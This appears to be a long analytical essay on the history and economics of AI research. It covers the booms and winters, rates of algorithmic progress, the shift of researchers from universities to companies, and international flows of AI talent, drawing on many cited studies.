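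The number of papers might also affect how quickly a field takes up new ideas. Johan Chu and James Evans argued in 2021, using citations among about 90 million papers, that large fields tend to keep citing the same papers. When thousands of papers are published each year, readers cannot study them all and fall back on well-known work, so new papers rarely gain enough attention to displace the most-cited ones. In Jones's equation, this would be a reason to set λ below 1, since each additional researcher would make the others' ideas a little harder to notice.

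However, citations measure progress only indirectly, and AI does not fit the argument neatly. Researchers can clearly move to a new subject quickly, since Stanford HAI counts about 34,000 papers in 2024 on generative AI, a term the field had hardly used a decade earlier. This shift may have left other approaches with less attention. *A narrowing of AI research?* found that by 2020 symbolic methods and statistical techniques outside deep learning were already a shrinking share of AI papers on arXiv. The total number of papers would be the same whether researchers had moved to better ideas or crowded into one promising area.

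## Research effort and progress through the booms and winters of AI

Since 2012, AI has gained staff, papers and computing power while its systems have improved, so recent data alone cannot show which of these caused the others. Earlier decades offer a better test because AI funding sometimes fell, in periods known as "AI winters". In Jones's equation, a smaller workforce slows progress immediately. If this holds for AI, its systems should have improved more slowly during the winters.

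### From the founding years to the cuts of the 1970s

About ten people founded the field of AI at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, with a $7,500 grant from the Rockefeller Foundation. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), AI research expanded in 1962, when ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency (later DARPA), opened an office for computing research. Project MAC, which ARPA funded at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, according to Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, and most of the money went to MIT and Stanford.

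Relying on so few funders was risky. In 1966 a scientific panel called ALPAC reported so critically on machine translation that American funding for it dried up. In 1973, in a report for Britain's Science Research Council, the mathematician James Lighthill opposed funding a general science of machine intelligence. The council had commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from the country's main AI laboratory, in Edinburgh. That year, the US Congress also barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose.

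Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates the first winter to about 1974–80, but the number of people interested in AI grew faster in those years than before. Membership of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by mid-1978. Its annual growth rate rose from about 19 percent before the Lighthill report to about 23 percent after it. Membership is a loose measure of research effort, since some members worked in other fields and only thought AI might be useful to them. The cuts mainly affected a few leading laboratories, so research funding could have fallen while the number of people rose.

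### The 1980s boom and the fall after 1987

The next boom centred on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The best-known example, XCON, worked out which parts customers of the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) needed for their computers. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Companies invested about $1 billion in expert systems in 1985, according to *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026).

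Governments joined in after Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. Britain responded with the Alvey programme and Europe with ESPRIT. The US Strategic Computing Initiative spent an extra $1 billion on chips, computer designs and AI between 1983 and 1993, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002).

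Spending probably grew faster than useful effort. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that in 1984 anyone with a few months of AI experience could find well-paid work. Some of the new money therefore went into higher wages, and some of the new staff were beginners.

The boom ended when companies found that expert systems were unreliable outside narrow subjects and expensive to maintain. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and at the end of that year DARPA abandoned its plan for a self-driving military vehicle. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell until about 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s, according to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*.

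University research seems to have held up better than attendance. In 1990, three years after the crash, AAAI reported "continuing growth of research activity" and more submissions to its conference. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. According to AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research*, the budget of the US National Science Foundation division that funds most of the foundation's AI work grew by 530 percent over the 15 years from 1996, or about 13 percent a year. That division also funds other computer science, so the figure is only a rough guide to AI funding.

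Commercial interest returned after 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network, won the ImageNet image recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 percent, against 25 percent for its rivals. Annual funding for AI start-ups grew more than eightfold between the start of 2012 and the end of 2016, to $5 billion, AI Impacts reports. Attendance at six of the largest AI conferences grew 21 percent a year between 2011 and 2018, to 27,396, according to AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance*.

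### How fast programs improved

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) is the broadest record of progress in these decades. Grace collected competition results, ratings and published tests for several kinds of program and, where possible, separated the effect of better algorithms from that of faster computers.

Chess has one of the longest records. Elo ratings predict how well one player or program will score against another. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. At that rate, a program would score about 95 percent against one from ten years earlier. Grace also studied programs for the board game Go and two kinds of solver. SAT solvers look for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions, and mixed integer programming solvers find the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send.

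| Area | Average improvement | Contribution of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year | About half, but very uncertain |
| Go | About one stone (one rank) a year | About half |
| Mixed integer programming | Speed doubled each year | None, since the tests used the same hardware |
| SAT, industrial and handcrafted problems, 2007–11 | 19% less time each year | Small, since the hardware changed little |
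| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year | Unclear |
| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |

Overall, Grace found that better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. These rates may be too high for software in general, because people are more likely to report on problems where progress has been fast. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Thompson and Sherry, 2022) criticises earlier claims about algorithmic progress for using inadequate data or narrow problems. It draws on 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers.

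Grace's sixth area, machine learning, has no single rate of progress. In parsing (working out the grammatical structure of sentences), reported accuracy rose from 60–77 percent in 1989 to 90 percent in 1992, and then only to 93 percent by 2008. The error rate more than halved in three years of the winter, then fell by only about a third in the next 16. The tests differed, so these numbers are not strictly comparable. But the early jump came as researchers replaced handwritten grammar rules with statistics from large collections of text, a change that Communications of the ACM dates to about 1992.

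Speech recognition also improved through the winter. In 1984 an IBM system could recognise 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence. In 1997 Dragon Systems released a program for personal computers that could transcribe continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. Ordinary conversation remained difficult. In 2012 the speech researcher Roger Moore thought error rates for it were levelling off at 20 to 50 percent.

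Computers became faster throughout the booms and winters. According to a 2004 report that Grace quotes, they became about 1,000 times faster between 1970 and 1995, doubling in speed every two and a half years, and that period includes most of both winters. The table shows measures of research effort alongside progress. Its chess figures are long-run averages, but Grace found that chess progress was smooth from the 1960s until about 2008.

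| Period | Effort | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–73 | SIGART membership up 19% a year | Chess programs gained about 40 Elo points a year |
| 1973–78, after the cuts | SIGART membership up 23% a year | Chess programs gained about 40 points a year |
| 1980–86, the boom | About $1 billion invested in 1985; attendance peaked in 1986 | Chess programs gained 40 to 50 points a year |
| 1986–99, the fall | Conference attendance fell | Chess programs gained about 50 points a year; integer programming speed doubled each year; parsing errors more than halved in 1989–92 |
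| 2011–18, the new boom | Conference attendance up 21% a year | Compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months |

The last figure comes from OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, which found that this compute fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. The measurements start with AlexNet, so they cannot show whether efficiency improved faster during the boom than before it.

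### Does effort drive progress?

There is little historical evidence that progress rises and falls with the field's total effort within a few years. Chess programs improved at a similar rate whether or not AI was in fashion. SAT solvers improved less steadily. The time they needed fell by 13 percent a year between 2007 and 2009 and by 36 percent a year between 2009 and 2011. As Grace points out, the number of people working on such a problem probably changes little over so short a time, so the sudden speedup probably had a cause other than effort.

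This is a weak test, though, because nobody knows how much effort went into each kind of program. Individuals, pairs and university teams wrote most Go programs, and integer programming belongs to a separate field, operations research, so cuts to AI budgets may hardly have affected either. Even when one person writes a chess program, outsiders rarely know how many hours it took or how many of the ideas came from other people.

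Chess programmers also began to share far more of their work. Robert Houdart, whose program Houdini led the ratings in 2013, credited open-source programs with much of its strength. Ratings jumped in 2008 but barely improved over the next five years, even though sharing should have made each programmer more productive. Progress might have been even slower without sharing, but the ratings are not enough to determine that.

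Research effort may also take decades to produce results. In 1971 ARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to speech recognition, and Dragon's 1997 product grew out of work done under that programme at Carnegie Mellon University more than 20 years earlier. AlexNet's victory came 26 years after an influential 1986 paper on how to train neural networks. The spending of the 1980s could therefore have contributed to the progress of the 2000s and 2010s. But a theory that allows any delay from zero to 26 years can fit almost any history, particularly one with only two downturns.

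### Does progress attract effort?

The timing of the booms fits this explanation better. XCON was already in use when companies rushed into expert systems, and the surge in start-up funding followed AlexNet. If success attracts researchers, effort and progress will be correlated even if the new researchers achieve nothing. An analyst who attributes the whole correlation to effort will overestimate how much progress additional researchers would bring.

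Funders responded to expectations as much as to results, and steady gains in chess did not prevent either winter. ARPA's speech programme aimed for a system that could recognise 1,000 words. One of its systems, HARPY, came close to the original goals and may have exceeded them. But the agency and the researchers disagreed about how to run the tests, and the programme ended without the planned second phase.

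Politics also affected research funding. Roland and Shiman describe two explanations for the Strategic Computing Initiative. Many of its veterans believed that advances in chips had created a technical opportunity, while others would point to the Cold War, the Reagan administration's military build-up and fear of Japanese competition. If the second explanation is right, the initiative is a better test of whether effort drives progress, because its funding was not a response to recent progress. The initiative produced useful technology, including better speech recognition, but the overall result was poor because it never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised.

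### Does hardware drive both?

Better hardware can explain why progress continued through the winters, because a faster computer lets the same chess program examine more positions. Software improvements also contributed. On equal hardware, the top program in Grace's 2013 data was rated 256 points above the best program of 2006, a gain of about 37 points a year, although nearly all of it came in one jump.

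Hardware also helps explain when neural networks succeeded. In an email that Grace quotes, the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun wrote that AlexNet used his "good old convolutional net", a design from many years earlier. He credited its success to a very efficient implementation for graphics chips, which let the team train a model in about a week on one machine and try many variations.

Hardware explains much less about funding. Computers became faster throughout the 1990s while attendance at AI conferences fell. Cheaper computers even helped end the 1980s boom, since the makers of specialised AI machines could not compete with general-purpose workstations. Faster hardware also did not make every method work. The planners of the Strategic Computing Initiative assumed that existing expert systems would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved, but the systems remained brittle after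 computers did improve.

### The groups that kept neural networks alive

By the 1980s, mainstream AI meant symbolic, rule-based methods. Elaine Rich dismissed neural networks in two sentences of her 1983 textbook. By the 1990s, both approaches were unfashionable among academics, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*. A few groups continued much of the work on neural networks, led by Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, LeCun in New York, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Lugano, Switzerland.

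They achieved more than their small numbers would suggest. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students took a neural network for speech recognition to Microsoft, and within months it matched a system that the company had worked on for more than a decade. Hinton also built AlexNet with two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. By contrast, Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, which began in the 1980s, set out to write down everyday knowledge as rules, and he expected this to take about 2,000 person-years. By 2017 Cyc had 24.5 million rules and was still nowhere near general intelligence, according to IEEE Spectrum.

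Total headcount can therefore be a poor measure of useful effort. Most AI researchers in 1986 worked on methods that contributed little to the progress after 2012. Including them makes research productivity look lower than it was among the people working on neural networks. But excluding them relies on hindsight, because few people in 1986 could have known which approach would succeed, and the effort needed to find a good method includes the effort spent trying others. The small neural network groups also depended on work done outside their laboratories, including graphics chips and large collections of labelled images. The full count may still be the right one for estimating what a whole field achieves with its people.

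Many of the people who mattered most would not have appeared in a count of AI researchers. Neural network specialists often called their work machine learning or pattern recognition. When the main European AI conference invited machine learning researchers onto its programme committee in 2011, few were interested. IBM did not regard its speech recognition research as AI either. Companies that had built expert systems began to call similar products "business logic", so some of the apparent fall in AI work after 1987 was a change of name.

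The conferences being counted also changed. Two general conferences dominated AI in the 1980s, but by the early 2010s researchers had spread across about a dozen specialised ones. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026) covers only the years from 2010 onward, after both winters.

Even the dates of the winters are uncertain. Wikipedia now dates the second winter to 1987–2000, but an earlier version of the article dated its end to 1993, and Senator puts it in the mid-1990s. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so this progress came during the winter by Wikipedia's current dates but after it by Senator's.

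## The move of AI researchers from universities to companies

In 2013 Google bought a start-up that had grown out of Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory in Toronto. Hinton joined Google with Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, the two students who had built AlexNet with him. Many other researchers have since moved from universities to companies. Companies now employ about two thirds of AI researchers in the United States and release nearly all of the best-known models, but university researchers still write most of the papers.

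### Researchers, new PhDs and professors

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed figures on people. It matched people who had published research papers to confidential US employment records, and followed 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. Earlier studies mostly traced researchers through their papers, so they lost track of people who stopped publishing when they changed jobs.

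Industry's share of these researchers rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. "Industry" here means any employer other than a college or university, including hospitals as well as technology companies. The share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2 percent to 3.4 percent during the 2010s and early 2020s. Among those under 40, it reached 6.6 percent in 2021. About 70 percent of the people who left stayed in industry over the next five years.

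Many more AI researchers now go to companies straight after their doctorates than in 2011. That year, 40.9 percent of new AI PhDs went to industry and 41.6 percent to academia, according to Stanford HAI. Boston's *AI in Academia* reports that industry's share peaked at 77 percent in 2022 and had fallen to 62.75 percent by 2024, when academia's share was 31.59 percent.

Despite this fall, companies hired about as many new AI PhDs in 2024 as in 2022. The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada grew by 22 percent over those two years, and Stanford HAI found that all of the growth went to academia. For every 100 graduates in 2022 there were 122 in 2024, and about 77 went to industry in each year. Some of the other graduates may have preferred a university, and some may have failed to find a job at a company.

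The fall may also have been temporary. The Computing Research Association (CRA) runs an annual survey that covers PhDs in all of computing. Among 63 departments that answered every year, industry's share of new PhDs fell from 63.1 percent in 2022 to 54.8 percent in 2024, then recovered to 61.4 percent in 2025. These figures leave out graduates whose first job is unknown, who made up about 28 percent of all American PhDs in the 2025 survey. None of these series include students who leave before finishing.

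Far fewer professors have left, but each would have taught many students. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, searched LinkedIn for AI professors at North American universities, partly by looking up 7,650 reviewers and committee members from three large conferences. They found 211 professors who took a company job or founded a start-up between 2004 and 2018. Only one left in 2004, compared with 40 in each of 2017 and 2018. The true numbers are probably higher, because the LinkedIn sample included an average of only 71 percent of AI professors at the four universities checked.

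Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 22 of the 211, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12. The professors who left were also increasingly prominent. Between 2005 and 2011, those leaving in a given year accounted for about 5 percent of all citations to AI professors at the universities they left, a share that rose to almost 19 percent by 2018.

### Models and papers

Companies' lead is largest in models. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 87 came from industry, one from academia and five from collaborations between the two, according to Stanford HAI. These numbers may change as Epoch AI, which compiles the list, adds more models, but no plausible revision would close the gap between industry and academia. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a web summary, already lists 59 notable models from the United States and 35 from China, compared with 50 and 30 in the full chapter.

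The count understates universities' contribution. It covers finished models, so a professor who invents a better training method gets no credit when a company uses it. Releasing a model also takes far more money than writing a paper, and a company may release several versions in a year. OpenAI had 19 models on the list for 2025.

Academia produced 68.1 percent of AI publications in 2024, government institutions 12.4 percent and industry 11.5 percent. Companies have a larger share of papers at leading AI conferences. The share with at least one company author rose from 22 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020, according to a 2023 *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, summarised in MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*. This figure is higher than 11.5 percent partly because the article counts a paper with one company author and five academics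 as an industry paper.

Counts of the most-cited papers have the same problem. According to Stanford HAI, industry's contribution to the annual top 100 fell from 19 papers in 2022 to six in 2024. But Google appears on seven of the 2024 papers and Microsoft on five, so the six must leave out papers that companies wrote with universities. The fall may mean that companies are keeping their best ideas to themselves, or that they are publishing more of them with academic partners. The 2024 papers have had little time to be cited, so the ranking may change.

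| Measure | Industry's share, earlier | Industry's share, latest |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in the United States | 48% (2001) | 68% (2019) |
| New AI PhDs in the United States and Canada | 41% (2011) | 63% (2024) |
| Ten largest AI models of the year | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Notable AI models | — | 92% (2025) |
| Papers at leading conferences, with any company author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
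| All AI publications | — | 11.5% (2024) |

### Why researchers leave

AlexNet's success in 2012 showed that neural networks could improve greatly with more data and computing power, and technology companies already had large amounts of both. Neural network specialists could therefore achieve more at these companies than at universities, which made them more valuable to the companies. Companies competed to hire from this small group, and the specialists' pay rose.

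Akcigit and colleagues found that the top 1 percent of AI researchers in industry earned about $595,000 a year in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. Pay for the top 1 percent in academia rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap grew fivefold, and the true gap is probably larger because the records omit the value of unexercised share options. Average academic pay in AI fell by 22 percent after inflation, though much of the drop probably reflects a growing number of PhD students and part-time teachers in the data.

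Very high salaries at the top are a poor guide to what an ordinary researcher gains by leaving. Akcigit and colleagues estimated that gain by comparing AI academics who moved to industry with those who moved to another university. Three years after the move, those in industry earned 63 percent more. Among scientists in all fields, the premium was 23 percent.

Companies also attract researchers with their computing power. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson compared image recognition models by their number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) as a rough guide to computing power. In 2021 the average industry model was 29 times as large as the average academic one. In Canada, academics' demand for graphics chips on the national research computing platform had grown 25-fold since 2013, and the platform could meet only about 20 percent of that demand. Thompson told MIT Sloan that the cost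 of deep learning was pricing academics out.

Public budgets for AI are small compared with industry's. American government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, as much as Google's parent company spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. Ahmed and colleagues put industry's worldwide spending on AI at more than $340 billion in 2021, but a total that large must include much besides research.

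Companies also hold data that universities cannot easily collect. For example, WhatsApp users sent about 100 billion messages a day in 2020. A company can also put a researcher's idea into a product with millions of users, which some researchers value for its own sake.

From 2017 these advantages increasingly favoured large firms. That year, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which improves reliably with more data and computing power. According to Akcigit and colleagues, the share of academics under 40 who left each year for firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees then rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent, while the share who left for smaller or younger firms stayed at 2.6 percent. The timing fits this explanation, but large technology firms could also have hired more for other reasons.

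Some researchers work for a university and a company at the same time. Seventy of Gofman and Jin's 211 professors kept a university post. Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of academic AI researchers with a second job rose from 9.9 percent in 2001–16 to 11.5 percent in 2017–21, and their records miss most consulting work.

### What happens to the students

A professor who leaves stops training students, which may limit the supply of future researchers. Gofman and Jin looked for this effect in the start-ups that students founded. Their sample contains 504 people who graduated from 84 North American universities between 2010 and 2018 and later founded AI companies. For each graduating class at each university, they calculated the share of AI professors who had left in the preceding years, then compared this share with the number of founders.

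A one-standard-deviation increase in departures of tenured professors four to six years before students graduated was associated with nearly 5 percent fewer AI founders and 20 percent less early funding for their companies. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect, and neither did departures of untenured professors. Gofman and Jin conclude that students who arrived after a professor had left missed out on knowledge that those already enrolled had gained from that professor.

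Professors do not leave at random, so a declining university might lose both its staff and its ambitious students. Several checks make this explanation less likely. The departures had no effect on other information technology start-ups from the same universities. Local economic trouble is also a poor explanation, since 87 percent of the founders set up their companies in a different city. The departures did not seem to damage later recruitment either, as the affected universities continued to attract PhD students who won prestigious AI fellowships.

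The effect on founders is small in absolute terms. The average university produced 0.67 AI founders a year, so a 5 percent fall means about one fewer founder per university every 30 years. Founding a company is also quite different from doing research. The study is good evidence that students learn something from AI professors that they cannot easily get elsewhere, but it does not measure how many future researchers the field loses.

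### How the research changes

Researchers publish much less after they move to companies. In the comparison by Akcigit and colleagues, those who went to industry wrote about 65 percent fewer papers a year by the third year than those who changed universities, and obtained more than six times as many patents. The two groups had followed similar trends before moving, which suggests that the new employer caused most of the change. A patent makes an invention public but lets the owner stop others from using it.

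Paper counts therefore miss some of the growth in research effort. If every company researcher wrote 65 percent fewer papers than an academic, the rise in industry's share of researchers from 48 to 68 percent would reduce the average number of papers per researcher by nearly a fifth, even with everyone working as hard as before. That is only about 1 percent a year over 18 years, so it cannot explain much of the disagreement between estimates of the field's growth.

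Companies also disclose less about the models they release. According to Stanford HAI, notable models in 2020 were about as likely to have open-source training code as unreleased code. By 2025, only four of the 95 notable models had open-source training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size or training time of several of their largest models.

In Jones's equation, secrecy would lower λ, the exponent that measures how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time. If one company finds that a method fails and tells nobody, its rivals may repeat the experiment. But researchers who change jobs carry some of this knowledge with them, and nobody has measured how much duplication remains.

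Companies may also study a narrower range of subjects. *A narrowing of AI research?* found that private-sector researchers tend to specialise in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power. They do less work on other methods, on the social effects of AI and on uses such as health. If deep learning runs into limits, the field may take longer to recover because it has neglected the alternatives. But deep learning has produced most of the recent progress, so concentrating on it may have been the right choice.

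The concentration of AI research in companies can also weaken outside checks on their systems. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, then at a university, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, showed that commercial face recognition systems were biased by race and gender. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson argue that academics will find such work harder if they cannot use companies' systems or build comparable ones.

### The case for research at companies

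Academics depend heavily on tools that companies have given away. Meta and Google developed PyTorch and TensorFlow, which many university groups use to build neural networks. Companies have also released trained models that academics could not have afforded to train themselves.

Companies also put AI results to use quickly. In many sciences, universities do basic research and companies later turn it into products, but in AI the same work is often both basic research and product development. The transformer, for example, was a basic advance that companies began using almost immediately.

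Company research also appears to be influential. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) reports that papers involving companies receive about twice as many citations as other AI papers. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson examined 20 standard tests of AI systems, in areas such as translation and image recognition. Industry, alone or with universities, held the best result 62 percent of the time before 2017 and 91 percent of the time from 2020.

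Neither result shows that researchers have better ideas at companies. Companies hire people who were already widely cited, so their papers would probably attract attention wherever they worked. A company can also get the top score on a test by training a larger model with a known method. To settle the question, an analyst would need to compare the same researchers' contributions to algorithmic efficiency before and after they moved. Akcigit and colleagues measured papers and patents instead, and say they did not try to determine the best division of researchers between universities and companies.

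The move may still have raised research effort, since a researcher with 29 times as much computing power can test ideas that would be impossible to test at a university. High pay may also keep people in AI who would otherwise have gone into finance.

### From large labs to new companies

Some of the best-known researchers have since left the large labs to start their own companies. Sutskever went from the University of Toronto to Google and then to OpenAI, where he was chief scientist, and now runs Safe Superintelligence. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has looked at how many senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind work at Safe Superintelligence and five other new companies.

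| Company | Founders and early staff from larger labs |
|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever and Daniel Levy, from OpenAI |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, from Google and Google DeepMind |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, from DeepMind |
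| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, with Junhyuk Oh and Wojciech Czarnecki |
| AMI Labs | Sanghyun Woo, from Google DeepMind, who joined in March 2026 |

FutureSearch could confirm only about 20 such people across the six companies, and even Reflection AI, with about 320 employees, has just a few. These moves also don't change industry's share of researchers, since the founders already worked at companies.

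Researchers' moves from large labs to new companies could affect the pace of research. A new company can pursue an idea that a large lab has rejected, and its founders bring methods that their old employers never published. But several small teams may repeat one another's experiments. Some researchers also lose working time because their contracts prevent them from joining a rival for six to 12 months. FutureSearch expects these delays, along with large retention payments, to slow the new companies' hiring.

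### Public computing power for universities

Several governments have tried to narrow the gap in computing power between universities and companies. Canada has offered a national computing platform to its academics for about a decade. In the United States, a task force proposed a National AI Research Resource with a public research cloud and shared datasets, and the National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024. China approved a national computing network that academics can use.

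Canada's experience suggests how large such programmes would have to be. If its platform met 20 percent of the demand for graphics chips, meeting all of it would have taken five times as many chips, and demand was still growing. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson set a more modest goal, which is for academia to do enough AI research to check companies' models and build alternatives that serve the public, whatever share of the total that is.

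More computing power would not address pay. Ahmed and colleagues cite the Canada Research Chairs, a programme that funds salaries and research, as a successful way to keep leading scientists at universities. In *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, Schneier warns wealthy institutions against trying to outbid technology companies for star researchers. He would rather universities changed how they organise and lead research, and used AI to help junior researchers with few resources.

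## Which countries train, employ and attract AI researchers

China publishes more AI papers than any other country, and half of the researchers who presented work at NeurIPS in 2025 began their careers there. The United States releases a larger number of notable models. It also has by far the most AI researchers among countries with comparable data, a group that excludes China. A country's rank therefore depends on whether the measure is researchers trained, researchers employed, papers published or notable models released.

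| Measure | United States | China | India | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS presenters who began their careers there (2025) | — | 50% | — | — |
| AI authors and inventors working there (2025) | 220,520 | — | 50,460 | About 165,000 in ten countries |
| AI publications (2024) | 7.3% | 17.8% | 7.6% | 11.1% |
| Papers among the year's 100 most cited (2024) | 46 | 41 | 4 | — |
| Notable models (2025) | 50 | 30 | — | 2 |

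### Papers and models

The publication shares are rough, because 39 percent of the AI papers that Stanford HAI counted for 2024 had no known country. If those papers were split among countries in the same proportions as the rest, China's share would be about 29 percent and the American share about 12 percent. Missing records may explain part of the 3-point fall in the American share that year. The data also leave out work that Chinese researchers publish in Chinese.

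Among the most-cited AI papers, the American decline was larger than the Chinese gain. The United States contributed to 64 of the top 100 papers from 2021, 58 from 2022, 50 from 2023 and 46 from 2024. China contributed to 33, 34, 34 and 41 in the same years. Almost all of China's gain came in 2024, and papers from that year had had the least time to collect citations. Other places gained too, including Australia, which rose from six papers in 2021 to 14 in 2024.

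A paper with authors in several countries is credited once to each country. The ten leading countries and territories together received 155 credits for the 100 papers of 2024, up from 144 in 2021, so some of the gains may reflect more international collaboration.

The American lead in models looks firmer. Both of Stanford HAI's counts for 2025 include about five American models for every three Chinese ones. Europe released two notable models, although the ten European countries in the data have three quarters as many AI authors and inventors as the United States. Since leading models are expensive to train, these counts partly measure where large companies invest.

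### Where leading researchers trained

Analysts have to track individual researchers to distinguish where they trained from where they work. MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute in Chicago, randomly selected papers accepted at NeurIPS 2019 and looked up about 700 of their authors, according to *Global AI Talent Flows* (2021). It recorded each person's undergraduate university, graduate school and current employer, and treated the country of the first degree as the country of origin.

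MacroPolo (2020) found that 53 percent of these researchers worked outside the country of their first degree. More than half of those who had moved came from China or India. Only one in ten of those with an American first degree worked abroad. An earlier estimate by MacroPolo (2019) covered about 2,800 Chinese researchers with papers at NeurIPS over the previous decade. About three quarters worked outside China, including some 1,700 in the United States.

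MacroPolo repeated the exercise for NeurIPS 2022. The United States was still the top destination, but its lead had shrunk. The share of the most select group of researchers who worked there fell from almost three fifths in 2019 to two fifths in 2022, according to MIT Technology Review (2024). MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* reports that people of American or Chinese origin made up 75 percent of the leading researchers at American institutions, up from 58 percent in 2019.

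The Economist traced the education of researchers who presented papers at NeurIPS in December 2025. For the first time, more of the papers had lead authors based in China than in either the United States or Europe. The share of presenters who began their careers in China rose from 29 percent in 2019 to 50 percent in 2025, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

A group's share of researchers can fall while its number grows. NeurIPS accepted about 1,430 papers in 2019 and 5,290 in 2025. If the number of presenters grew at the same rate, the number who started in China increased more than sixfold, while the number who started elsewhere increased about 2.6-fold. Because the conference now accepts many more papers, a "top" researcher of 2025 is not quite comparable with one of 2019. Counts based on NeurIPS also leave out researchers whose employers keep their work private.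 This probably understates the American share, because American companies train many of the most secret models.

City AM also cites a count by the research data company Digital Science, in which China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe combined. The count may well be right for people who publish, but it is weaker evidence about the staff of frontier labs.

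### Do Chinese researchers stay in the United States?

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed up on Chinese researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019. Of 100 leading ones, 87 were still doing research at American universities or companies in 2025, according to a summary in the newsletter Ben's Bites. The group shrank by about 2.3 percent a year, although some of the other 13 may have stopped doing research but stayed in the country.

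The best-known evidence of researchers returning comes from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. For *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced where the 223 researchers who wrote the company's first five papers had worked or studied. They could do this with confidence for 201 of them. The Hoover Institution reports that 171 of the 201 were at Chinese institutions and 15 at American ones. Only 49 had ever held an American research position, most of them for a year or less. Nearly 70 percent of those with American experience were working in China at the time of the study.

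The findings that 87 percent stayed and 70 percent returned are compatible because the two studies chose their people differently. Sheehan and Zhuang started with researchers who already had jobs in the United States, while Zegart and Johnston started with people who had written a Chinese company's papers, who would mostly be expected to be in China. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers train in the United States and 900 stay. If a Chinese company hires ten of the other 100, all its American-trained staff will be returnees, even though 90 percent of the researchers stayed. So although the DeepSeek figures are good evidence of how a Chinese lab finds its staff, they are a poor guide to how many Chinese researchers go home.

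In June 2026 the Hoover Institution extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known careers, 145 (53.5 percent) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions, down from 55.2 percent a year earlier. Eighty, or about 30 percent, had an American affiliation at some point, up from 24 percent in the first study. The update used a stricter rule for including authors, so small changes mean little, but there is no sign that DeepSeek is relying less on people with American experience. Those 80 are the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. Of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers, ten had spent their whole careers in China.

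China can evidently staff a leading lab mainly with people it trained itself. Doing so would also reduce the flow of new researchers to the United States, whether or not those already there stay. Sheehan and Zhuang see some signs, in limited data, that a growing share of talented Chinese researchers never leave China. Sheehan told KrASIA that doing the best AI research five or ten years ago required moving to the United States, but that China now has many opportunities to work at the forefront. ByteDance, Ant Group and other Chinese companies also recruit returnees at NeurIPS.

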